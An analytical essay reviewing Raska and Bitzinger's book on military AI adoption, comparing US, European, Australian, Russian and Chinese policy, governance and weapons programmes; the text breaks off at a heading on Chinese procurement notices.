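# The AI Wave in Defence Innovation: Raska and Bitzinger's comparison of military AI in major and middle powers

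## The book and its framework for comparison

*The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023) is a collection of essays on how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence and how governments try to control its military use. Its editors, Michael Raska and Richard A. Bitzinger, study military change at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Routledge published the book, and RSIS announced it on 21 April 2023. The introduction and ten chapters cover the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The contributors specialise in AI, technology governance and defence innovation, the process of turning new technology, organisation and doctrine into military capability.

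Military AI is the use of machine learning and other AI methods by armed forces, for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. The book covers major powers and middle powers. Middle powers are states that have advanced forces and industry but are less powerful than the United States or China. The book's main examples of them are Australia, Japan and South Korea.

Raska and Bitzinger open their introduction by asking how selected modern armed forces are pursuing AI as part of their modernisation, what strategic impact its development and deployment have, and which variables influence its adoption. A good description of each country would answer the first question, but answering the third requires comparable cases, and the chapters differ a good deal in the evidence they present. Only the opening passages of most chapters are public, so the last column of this table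 is based on titles and openings.

| Chapter | Author | Country or theme | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rickli and Mantellassi | Military uses of AI and international security | Theory |
| 2 | Nurkin | Governance of technology and security risks after COVID-19 | Theory |
| 3 | Canca | Putting an AI ethics framework into practice | Ethical method |
| 4 | Soare | Europe | Reading of official documents |
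| 5 | Stanley-Lockman | United States | Reading of official documents |
| 6 | Qi | China | Theory |
| 7 | Kozyulin | Russia: national AI strategy | Reading of official documents |
| 8 | Bendett | Russia: military AI | Tracking of programmes |
| 9 | Hinata-Yamaguchi | Japan and South Korea | Paired comparison |
| 10 | Devitt and Copeland | Australia | Reading of official documents |

The book has two chapters on Russia but only one each on the United States and China, although Soare, in *European Military AI*, calls those two countries the frontrunners in a race to adopt AI. The American chapter, Stanley-Lockman's *US Governance of Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, is about governance. The Chinese one, Qi's *China's Evolving AI Development*, starts from the proposition that technology is not apolitical or amoral. Neither looks like a counterpart to Bendett's *Military AI Developments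 in Russia* (2023), which begins with state programmes, funding and research. The book may therefore be more informative about what Russia is building than about what the United States and China are, which would be odd in a comparison of capabilities.

*Reshaping National Security and the Future of Warfare*, a review article in the journal *Insight Turkey*, reports that the book sorts opinion on AI's strategic impact into three camps. Optimists expect AI to change the nature of war through decisions at machine speed, less uncertainty on the battlefield, and swarms of drones that fight without human intervention. Pragmatists expect real but narrower gains in logistics, reconnaissance, planning and training, with humans still making strategic decisions. Deniers doubt that AI is fit for combat at all, citing algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect, a shortage of military data, and the ease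 with which an enemy can fool the software. Better engineering could answer much of the deniers' case, but it would not settle the dispute between optimists and pragmatists, which depends largely on how much control commanders will choose to give AI.

Raska's own writing supplies most of the framework for the question about adoption. In *The Sixth RMA Wave*, Raska (2020) placed AI in a forty-year sequence of claims about revolutions in military affairs. A revolution in military affairs, or RMA, is a change in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to alter how wars are fought. The article appeared online in November 2020 and in print in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2021. The book's first chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* by Rickli and Mantellassi, cites it in the opening lines. Raska restated the argument in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a chapter that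 Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) published in 2022 from a December 2021 symposium.

### Five waves before AI

Raska's sequence begins with Soviet military thinkers in the early 1980s, who wrote of a "Military-Technical Revolution". The idea centred on the reconnaissance-strike complex, which linked sensors, computers and accurate long-range weapons so that a force could quickly hit whatever it found. In *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, Watts (2011) dates the start of the Soviet discussion earlier, to the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union developed the theory first, while the United States was laying much of the technological groundwork.

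The second wave came in the early 1990s, when American strategists adopted and reworked the idea. In 1992 the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that studies long-term military trends, began circulating a paper by Andrew Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel. Watts recounts that Krepinevich explored the hypothesis that the Soviet theorists were right, and that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would fundamentally change how wars are fought.

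In the mid-to-late 1990s the hypothesis met with enthusiasm, in a debate that Raska calls "technophilic". The best-known product of that debate was network-centric warfare, the idea that forces become stronger by sharing data through a common network. The fourth wave, called defence transformation, came in the early 2000s, when US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld tried to put part of the programme into practice. The fifth wave began in 2005. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan posed problems that the programme had not solved, and critics began to question the whole idea of disruptive change.

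Raska attributes the disappointment to ambitions that nearly always exceeded the available technology, organisations and budgets. Armed forces mostly fitted digital equipment to the ships, aircraft and vehicles they already had, improving them in small, almost continuous steps. Some of the ideas, including network-centric warfare, matured, but without the break with the past that their advocates had announced. Raska also takes two arguments from the sceptics. The first is that planners treated hard strategic problems as technical ones and forgot that enemies adapt. The second is that once "a new way of fighting" could justify almost any proposal, the phrase no longer helped anyone choose between proposals and came to be used to justify budgets.

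This history is a useful warning, but it is weaker statistical evidence than five failures out of five would be. The Soviet wave was mostly theory, and the early American one was mostly assessment. The debate of the late 1990s did include a programme, but only defence transformation was a sustained attempt to reorganise a large force around the idea. The fifth wave consisted of criticism. That leaves perhaps one or two real trials, mostly American, from which to estimate how often military revolutions deliver. The more transferable lesson is that invention was rarely the slow part.

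### What sets the AI wave apart

Raska dates the sixth round from the mid-2010s and calls it the AI wave, meaning thinking and investment driven by AI and autonomous systems. *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, a commentary in *Insight Turkey*, quotes his journal article's claim that the new wave "signifies a real disruptive shift in warfare". But in the NIDS chapter he sets aside the question of whether the wave has proved disruptive, which is a matter for later evidence. He names three drivers that distinguish this wave from earlier ones.

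The first is competition between great powers. Raska argues that for the first time in decades, the United States faces a strategic peer, China, that can carry out an AI-based RMA of its own. He therefore sees the main question as whether Chinese or Russian efforts can cancel, or at least weaken, the American one. A new system could work as promised and still give its owner no advantage over a rival that has one too. The narrowing margin also gives each side a reason to hurry, whatever it believes about the technology's ultimate importance.

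The second driver is commercial innovation. In earlier decades, large arms manufacturers led the development of military technology, with some help from civilian products. Now much of the relevant work begins in commercial firms as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and armed forces adopt it later. This process is called spin-on. The *Insight Turkey* commentary distinguishes it from military-civil fusion, in which civilian and military developers work together from the earliest stage of research and share knowledge. The commentary puts global commercial research spending at around ten times military research spending, but it cites a 2006 paper, so the ratio is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a current figure.

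Raska leans towards the view that spin-on spreads military AI more widely, arguing that advanced small states and middle powers such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel can now develop their own niche technologies. The *Insight Turkey* commentary is more doubtful. It warns that the AI wave could become a "big boys' club" of a few countries with the industry and money to absorb commercial technology, though it allows that smaller forces could add simple robots, some AI and offensive cyber tools quite cheaply. The two positions are closer than they look, because many states can buy a capable drone but few can rebuild a force around networks of such machines. How widely AI appears to have spread depends on whether one counts the purchases or the rebuilt forces.

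The remaining driver is the human role in combat. Raska writes that AI could help at every step of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), from collecting data to recommending a course of action. He borrows a list of six kinds of AI from a study by RAND, an American research organisation: computer vision, language processing, rule-based expert systems, planning systems, machine learning, and robotics. Several of these leave a person formally in charge while shaping what that person sees and which options they consider. Lethal autonomous weapon systems are the extreme case, since once activated they select and attack targets without further human action. Raska notes a tension within defence ministries over whether their ethics work should concentrate on these weapons or cover all military AI. The choice matters when comparing countries, because a country might have a careful policy on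 autonomous weapons but few rules for the software that recommends targets to its officers.

### From technology to capability

Drivers explain why many states want military AI, but not why some get further with it than others. To explain this difference, Raska (2020) had already proposed placing countries along three axes in *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*. This framework builds on a 2013 chapter that he and Bitzinger wrote about China's place in the world's defence economy.

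The first axis describes where a country's ideas come from. Emulation means importing tools and methods by imitating another force; adaptation means adjusting the means a force already has; innovation means developing new technologies, tactics and structures. The second axis, taken from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, follows a technology through speculation, experimentation and implementation. Experimentation is visible in signs such as battle laboratories and trial units, and implementation in new formations, revised doctrine, budget funding, new career paths, and field exercises with the new equipment. The third axis measures how far the organisation itself has changed, from exploration through modernisation to transformation. Raska also ranks defence industries in tiers, with innovators at the technological frontier on top, then those that adapt and modify advanced systems, then those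 that copy.

The scheme can show that a country is ahead in some respects and behind in others, which a single ranking would hide. Writing in 2020, Raska placed the United States ahead in technology and concepts but found it relatively slow to change its organisations. He considered China still mostly a "fast follower", or else an innovator in selected niches. In his assessment, Russia was answering American and Chinese programmes with similar but narrower ones, and struggled to fund them over time.

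The scheme has weaknesses too. Raska defines exploration as including both speculation and emulation, so the third axis partly repeats the other two. The scheme has no thresholds, so two careful analysts could place the same country differently without either being plainly wrong. The indicators of implementation are the strongest part, because an outsider can check whether a new unit exists or an exercise took place.

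In the NIDS chapter, Raska says a country's success in moving along the axes depends on sustained funding, organisational expertise (including sizeable military and commercial research bases) and institutional agility. He says technological innovations in themselves will not be the main factor. A force must also maintain its existing capabilities while it changes, which limits how much it can commit to any one programme.

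The first obstacle Raska describes is trust. In a safety-critical system, where an error can kill, a commander needs to know how the software will behave in new conditions, including against tactics an enemy has just invented. Raska cites a warning from the engineer Missy Cummings that similar promises have often ended in costly failures. Adversarial machine learning makes the problem worse, because an opponent can feed a system false data so that it reaches a wrong conclusion. Raska suggests that this could prove more disruptive to international security than the technology itself. That is speculation, but he has a sound underlying point, since an AI system that performs well in a test may still fail when an opponent tries to deceive it.

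The last obstacle is the need to link systems across services. Sensor-to-shooter networks show why this is hard. Such a network, which some air forces pursue under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), is meant to gather data from many sources, identify a target and assign it to whichever weapon is best placed, in the air, on the surface or under water. Suppose an air force drone detects a missile launcher and a navy ship is in the best position to strike it. Software must then identify the launcher, the network must carry the data from the air force to the navy, an authorised officer must approve the strike, and the ship must receive coordinates its weapon can use.

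In an invented example, each of the chain's five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, so the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time. Raising the software's accuracy to 99% lifts the total only to about 65%, while raising the last three steps to 97% each instead lifts it to about 74%. Those three steps depend on shared data standards, agreements about who may order what, and joint training. A ministry can buy the best image recognition on the market and still have a network that seldom works because two services never agreed on how to communicate. Raska allows that AI may make some of the linking easier, but the people in the chain also have to trust each new AI component.

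### Gaps in the comparison

The book applies these ideas loosely, though they would support a strict comparison in which every country is judged on the same axes and against the same conditions. Bendett begins with programmes and funding, Qi with the social and political character of technology, and the Australian authors with a test flight. This lets each specialist write about what matters most in the country concerned, but leaves the comparison largely to the reader. The contents list has no concluding chapter that scores the countries side by side, and only the chapter on Japan and South Korea is explicitly presented as a direct comparison of two states.

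The book also has no separate chapters on India, Israel, Singapore or the United Kingdom, although Raska names Israel and Singapore as examples of smaller states that the AI wave could favour. The three middle powers the book covers are all wealthy American allies, so if they resemble one another, readers cannot tell whether the reason is their size, their alliance or their wealth. A later collection by other scholars covers 25 countries.

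Some of the evidence was also old by the time the book came out. A draft of the Australian chapter, Devitt and Copeland's *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (2021), circulated as a preprint in December 2021, sixteen months before publication. A revised version mentions Australian support for Ukraine in March 2022, but the published chapter still opens with a flight from February 2021. The sources in the opening lines of Soare's chapter date from 2018 to 2020. If the other contributors wrote on a similar schedule, the book describes military AI as it stood before most of the fighting in Ukraine and before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This matters less for accounts of legal duties or of how a ministry is organised than for accounts of budgets and fielded systems, where a country's position can change greatly in two years.

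## Evidence from official policy: the United States, Europe and Australia

The American, European and Australian chapters rely mainly on official documents. American policy has changed so much since the book was published that it now provides a rough test of Stanley-Lockman's main question.

### The United States and the moral high ground

In her chapter, subtitled "Competitive Advantage from the Moral High Ground?", Stanley-Lockman asks whether a military that governs AI ethically gains an advantage over its rivals or merely accepts limits that they do not. She opens by arguing that governance matters especially for AI because it is a general-purpose technology that affects every part of the economy and society.

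Credible rules could give a military an advantage by building trust, which would leave it with more usable AI than it would have without them. An officer who doubts a targeting aid will check every suggestion by hand, and the software will save no time. An ally that doubts how the Americans will use its data may withhold it, and a company that dislikes the likely uses of its product may refuse to sell. Stanley-Lockman made the argument about users in a 2021 study that Devitt and Copeland quote, saying that building ethics into design and acquisition is also a way to build trust in the systems by the time they enter service. Allies already had an institution, the American-led AI Partnership for Defense, whose 16 members included Australia, Japan and South Korea.

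However, rules take time, and a rival that skips them may field its systems first. Devitt and Copeland divide trust into competence (skill and reliability) and integrity (motives and honesty). A force that tests its systems rigorously could still earn much of the trust that rests on competence, even without an ethics policy.

In January 2026 the Pentagon made speed its priority in adopting AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, ordered its components to become an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.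 One of his seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

Hegseth kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Under his policy, models must be free of ideological "tuning", and suppliers' usage policies must not restrict lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

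Two presidential documents followed in June. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence. It also directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly does not create a power to require licences.

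The second document matters more for the armed forces. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum of 5 June known as NSPM-11, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. President Trump's memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must test and validate their systems and ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor a system and correct it. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

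Commentators disagree about the direction of this policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance, citing the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC, an American privacy group, makes its opposition clear in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Much of this disagreement comes from using different baselines. Klare compares the June documents with the administration's own earlier statements, and the language on testing is firmer than it was in January, while Small Wars Journal compares NSPM-11 with the Biden memorandum. Both can be right, but the policy probably lies closer to the January strategy, since faster adoption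 is still its main aim.

The 2026 documents also differ on who must earn trust. In the argument for the moral high ground, a military earns the trust of others by how it behaves, whereas in these documents suppliers are mainly the ones who must earn the trust of the military. Klare recounts the dispute behind this change. In February the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". A quarrel over ethical limits disrupted the supply of a leading model, which is roughly what one would expect from the trust argument. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements with eight leading AI companies in May, so the damage to supply looks limited so far. The Pentagon is such a large buyer that it may be able to find sellers even if it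 lacks the moral high ground. The effect on allies is harder to judge, because an ally that trusts American technology less may still have to buy it.

### Why Europe lags

Europe is in roughly that position. Soare begins her chapter with Europe's lag in AI investment and the geopolitical consequences of its dependence on others. Her RSIS commentary *European Defence and AI* (2021), published two years before the book, gives a fuller explanation, which has as much to do with organisation as with money.

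France was then the only one of the EU's 27 members with a dedicated strategy for AI in defence. The others differed widely in how far they had included military uses in their plans and research budgets, and Soare warned that separate national projects could produce systems unable to work together. In 2019, joint European spending on defence research and technology was only about 31% of its 2007 level, even though procurement was rising. Soare concluded that governments were readier to buy finished equipment than to develop it together. This pattern could easily sustain itself, because a ministry that buys abroad gets its equipment sooner but does not help build up a European supplier, so the next ministry faces the same choice.

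When European forces adopted AI, they mostly added it to existing programmes. Soare's examples are SCORPION, which modernises the French army's vehicles, and TEN, a German-Dutch project for battlefield communications. Both continued work that was at least a decade old. Raska would call this adaptation, which was the usual course in the earlier waves he describes. Soare objects that such small steps do not fit the EU's declared ambitions of global leadership in AI and "strategic autonomy", the ability to act without depending on others.

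Funding has changed the most since then. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, as saying in January 2026 that the EU was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China but was "radically increasing" them. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, supports FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI that can adapt when military data is scarce. It also supports EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. These sums are for research projects and give little indication of how much AI European forces will field.

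Money has done less to solve the other two problems. bne IntelliNews' *Europe's defence tech push risks outpacing strategy, Carnegie warns* (2026) reports an analysis by Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe, a research institute. She argues that the EU is funding defence technology without a clear idea of the wars it is preparing for, and that its flagship projects remain fragmented. She also cites estimates that the EU imports about 80% of its digital infrastructure. She considers self-sufficiency unrealistic and costly, but wants Europe to be able to keep operating if a supplier changes its terms. NSPM-11 addresses the same risk through contract clauses. Those clauses work best when suppliers are under the government's own jurisdiction, which is often not the case for European ministries that buy American cloud services.

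The division between the EU and NATO has also lasted. Soare counted only two exchanges between them on their AI strategies from 2018 to early 2021. The GLOBSEC US Foundation now describes NATO as mainly seeking interoperability between allied forces' systems, and the EU as mainly seeking control over critical technologies and industry. It warns of "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two drift apart without anyone deciding they should. Most European armies would have to satisfy both organisations with the same equipment.

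The EU's AI Act does little to harmonise military practice because it exempts exclusively military systems. Even brief civilian use brings a system under the Act, according to Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, whom Besliu interviewed. If an army developed drone software for finding people in ruined buildings and a civil protection agency borrowed it after an earthquake, the Act would apply to software that had not gone through the Act's conformity assessment during development. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that a check at that stage comes too late, since regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Gambula replies that military systems are still governed, as procurement and certification standards are in effect mandatory.

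Besliu adds that no EU institution can track a system funded by the European Defence Fund after its project ends, and contrasts this with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which oversees systems from development to deployment. A central office makes control possible, but it can also be used to speed up projects, which weakens the contrast. In the January strategy, Hegseth told the office to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and to rank AI projects by speed and impact.

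### Australia's legal review and ethics method

Australian policy starts from a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies or develops a weapon as well as when it buys one.

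According to Devitt and Copeland, an Article 36 review must consider any treaty or customary rule that bans or restricts the weapon, and compare the weapon's expected use with the rules on attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain, and precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Users of an autonomous weapon must therefore be reasonably confident about how it will behave before they deploy it. This standard is demanding for machine learning because each update can change a system's behaviour. A force that wants new models within 30 days of their release would have to decide which updates need another review.

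The Australian government has used these reviews to argue that a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons would be premature, because existing law is sufficient if states uphold it. In 2015, a Senate committee was "not convinced" that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only controls, and it recommended supporting international efforts at regulation. The government's position depends on states reviewing their weapons honestly and well, which outsiders can seldom check.

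Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and its partners produced *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* to address ethical and practical questions that a review of legality leaves open. The technical report grew out of a 2019 workshop with 104 participants from 45 organisations. Its method is built around five questions rather than a list of principles: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. It also gives project teams three tools. The first is a checklist covering the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, its human operators, the frameworks that apply, the experts involved and the testing. The second is a matrix that records each ethical risk and the planned response. The third, a formal Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan, is required from the contractor for larger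 programmes whose risks exceed a threshold.

The Loyal Wingman, the uncrewed aircraft whose 2021 test flight opens the chapter, can illustrate the method, although Devitt and Copeland do not apply it to the aircraft themselves. On that flight the aircraft followed a pre-programmed route under remote supervision, so the checklist's questions about safety and control would have been fairly simple. A later version might fly ahead of a crewed fighter and tell the pilot which other aircraft are hostile. The AI would then support a decision about a possible attack, and the team would have to explain how the pilot could question a label in the few seconds available. One entry in the team's risk matrix might look like this.

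| Field in the matrix | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Identifying aircraft from radar and camera data |
| Ethical facet | Law: telling military aircraft from civilian ones |
| Risk if nobody acts | The software labels an airliner hostile when jamming hides its identification signal |
| Action | Test with jammed data; require a second sensor to agree |
| Timeline | Before anyone fits weapons to the aircraft |
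| Intended outcome | An error rate below the limit set by the air force |
| Responsible person | The test manager, by name |
| Status | Open |

If the overall risk passed the threshold, the contractor would expand entries like this one into the formal plan, which officials could read alongside the Article 36 review before deciding whether to buy the aircraft. For traceability, the aircraft would need to log its sensor data, the software version and what the pilot saw. The form is useful because it makes a named person answer for a specific danger early in the design, but a commander, a lawyer or a minister still has to decide how low the error rate must be.

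Devitt led the writing of both the method and the chapter that recommends it, so the chapter is not an independent assessment. Stanley-Lockman, who had no such role in the chapter, called the method the clearest statement of ethical AI for defence among America's Indo-Pacific allies, but it was never government policy. Devitt and Copeland found that Australia had no AI governance framework specific to defence. It had civilian AI ethics principles, but these did not cover matters such as proportionality in attack.

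Australia has since filled that gap, at least on paper. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* came out in March 2026, more than four years after the first draft of the chapter, and covers every stage of a technology's life. According to the department's *Artificial intelligence* page, the policy requires lawful use, controls in proportion to risk, and adherence to a set of values that includes individual accountability, reliability, and AI whose workings people can explain.

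### From principle to procedure

Australia now faces the practical problem Canca writes about, which is how to implement an ethics framework. An official can agree that AI should be reliable without changing how they work. To turn the principle into a procedure, someone has to decide who tests the system, on what data, which results count as a failure, and who may stop the project if it fails. The risk matrix lists a responsible person, an action and a deadline, but the power to stop a project rests with the government, which makes decisions at each stage of a purchase.

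An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, finds the same kind of gap in targeting. It considers a soldier who has seconds to decide whether to approve a strike recommended by a coalition partner's AI software. The article agrees with the 2026 policy but notes that neither of the two main doctrine publications on targeting and the law of armed conflict yet explains what the policy requires of that soldier. "Individual accountability" establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but not how much checking would have been enough.

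Procedures can also fit some systems badly. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* supports the policy's emphasis on proportionate risk but questions how its traceability and accountability requirements will work for electronic warfare, the contest to jam, deceive and exploit signals. Electronic warfare software may have to change its response faster than a person can follow. Requiring approval of each change would make the software useless, but keeping a record for later review might work.

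The American strategy of January 2026 has the most developed procedures of all these documents. An office that refuses a request for data from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. Project leaders report every month, a board can waive rules, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. The strategy contains most of the procedures an ethics policy would need, but they are used to increase speed. NSPM-11 adds some safeguards, including a 120-day deadline for officials to submit standard testing methods, but it gives no comparable board the power to halt a system that fails the tests.

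### What official documents can establish

Strategies and directives are good evidence of what a government wants, which offices it has put in charge and which legal limits it accepts, but much poorer evidence of what its forces have in service or whether anyone follows the rules. Even the rules can be hard to establish. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records an update in January 2023. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by early September 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described that update as still pending in late July and urged officials to tighten the definitions.

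The directive's scope will depend on its wording. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A directive worded that way would cover targeting software that a policy on weapons alone can miss.

New institutions are somewhat better evidence, because creating them takes staff and money. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that on 30 September Hegseth announced a command to bring together and improve military drone operations. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on the guidance meant to turn the proposal into an organisation. On Raska's scale, the command would count as implementation once it had trained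 units and taken part in exercises, which neither the announcement nor the deadlines establish.

Turillazzi explains in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that Australia pays for military AI largely through the same programmes that fund connectivity, data infrastructure and command systems. An analyst could therefore read every Australian strategy and budget and still not know how much the country spends on AI. The analyst would also need test reports and operational records, which armed forces rarely release, to find out whether a legal reviewer ever rejected an AI system or how often commanders overrule one.

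## Evidence from strategies and weapons programmes: China, Russia, Japan and South Korea

The book has two chapters on Russia. In one, Kozyulin assesses the national AI strategy that President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019. In the other, Bendett calls the strategy a guiding document but looks for evidence in state programmes, academic research, private firms and state corporations. The two methods lead to rather different impressions of how much the Russian military matters to Russian AI.

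### Russia on paper and in the field

Russia's 2019 AI strategy reads mostly as economic policy. Bendett (2019) noted in *Sneak Preview* that a draft prepared by Sberbank, the country's largest bank, appeared to focus on science, universities and health care. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of the final text, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy's goals are a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy. One of its obligatory principles forbids using AI to harm people intentionally. Few weapons could comply with that principle, so the drafters presumably did not have the armed forces in mind. An analyst who had only this document might conclude that military AI was a minor matter in Russia.

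Russia's institutions suggest otherwise. The defence ministry created an AI department in 2021, and in 2022 Russia adopted an apparently classified concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Researchers using Bendett's approach can identify a new department even when its plans are secret.

The strategy is more useful for measuring Russia's progress. It was meant to make Russia one of the world's leaders in AI and reduce its dependence on others. Yet Russian media reported in August 2020 that the government had cut the federal AI project's four-year budget from 124.8 billion roubles to 27.7 billion, or about €400 million. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* cites a December 2025 assessment in which the state's own experts put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. It also cites a 2024 index that ranks Russia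 31st of 83 countries. Russia is well short of the strategy's main goal, which it is meant to reach by 2030.

Both methods show a state-led system that depends on the civilian economy. A 2021 study that Bendett co-wrote for the American research organisation CNA concludes that Russia's aims in AI and autonomy are best understood as part of its economic development and modernisation. Both methods also point to dependence on foreign technology. The Azure Forum's *Russian Military Debates AI Development and Use* (2023), which opens almost exactly as Bendett's chapter does, says that after the invasion of Ukraine Russian arguments about sovereignty turned into arguments for "technological sovereignty". The 2019 strategy had already listed this as a principle, but sanctions made dependence on foreign technology an urgent problem.

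The war has also tested each method's findings about weapons. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last part of a flight. One remedy is software that locks on to the target the pilot has chosen and steers towards it using the camera image alone. If the software also chose the target, the drone would be a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2023 the Azure Forum article described the Russian ministry's guiding approach as keeping a human in the loop, so that a person stays involved in the machine's decisions. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is moving incrementally towards autonomous decision-making, particularly in the units and weapons closest to the fighting.

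This supports Bendett's emphasis on projects. Strategy documents would still give a reader little warning of the shift. Bondar reports in a CSIS paper that federal, regional and sectoral strategies prioritise AI and unmanned systems but mostly describe them in civilian or dual-use terms.

Following projects has a different weakness, because much of the evidence comes from manufacturers. The Russian firm ZALA says its KUB attack drone can use AI to select and engage targets. However, *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in May 2024, found it often difficult to tell whether Russia's defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons, including in Ukraine. Videos of strikes seldom show who or what chose the target. Someone counting "autonomous" Russian weapons could also easily mix older automation with machine learning. The Soviet Granit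 anti-ship missile carried algorithms in an onboard computer in 1983, and Russian writers distinguish such "automation" from "intellectualisation", which involves machine learning.

The war is therefore better evidence for the direction Bendett describes than for the scale. Russia's lag in generative AI may matter less on the battlefield than the rankings suggest, because a small drone needs a compact vision model rather than a large language model. Access to chips probably matters more. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Kremlin is adapting Western chips, so Russia is still some way from technological sovereignty.

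### China's plan and Qi's objection

At an RSIS workshop in February 2026, Yang Zi of RSIS said Chinese observers were generally unimpressed by Russia's performance in the war in Ukraine (Seow, 2026, *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security*). They noted Russia's outdated command structures, poorly integrated services and limited use of electronic warfare against drones. They were more interested in how Ukraine combined drones with crewed forces, and in how cheap machines destroyed expensive ones. Yang expects China to concentrate on command systems, electronic warfare and logistics.

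Qi argues that a government cannot simply decide to have military AI and then build it. In the chapter's subtitle, Qi proposes going beyond "instrumentalism", the view that technology is a neutral tool for whoever holds it. In Qi's account, technological change also involves practices, regulation, industrial networks, infrastructure and the meanings people attach to technology. These elements shape one another, and change never proceeds in a straight line. On this view, Beijing can order its army to adopt AI, but the result will also depend on what firms can supply, what the rules allow and how officers work.

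Outside accounts of China's military AI usually start from doctrine. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, describe how Chinese leaders present the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as three stages. Mechanisation brought in advanced machinery, informatisation added networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI and other emerging technologies. The PLA calls war that uses AI in sensing, command and weapons "intelligentised warfare". The aim is to paralyse an enemy's military system by finding and striking its weak points, such as sensors and communication networks.

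This is close to the linear account that Qi rejects, but the two are compatible if the three stages describe what leaders intend and Qi describes what happens to those intentions. Several speakers at the RSIS workshop gave evidence that supports Qi. Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute argued that China is not a coherent actor in AI policy. The defence ministry shows little support for strong regulation, while the internet regulator wants tighter rules because it fears deepfakes could threaten domestic stability. The science ministry and technology firms want room to innovate, and the foreign ministry wants China to look responsible. Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong described Chinese policy as partly a reaction to American moves, including the Pentagon's 2014 "Third Offset" technology drive and the release of ChatGPT.

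However, Zeng also stressed that technology companies must operate within political limits set by the Communist Party. The state may be divided but still be by far the strongest participant. Another problem with Qi's argument is that almost any outcome could be called emergent. A more precise claim would be that what the PLA seeks depends partly on what the civilian economy can offer, and procurement records allow a rough test of that.

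### What the procurement notices show

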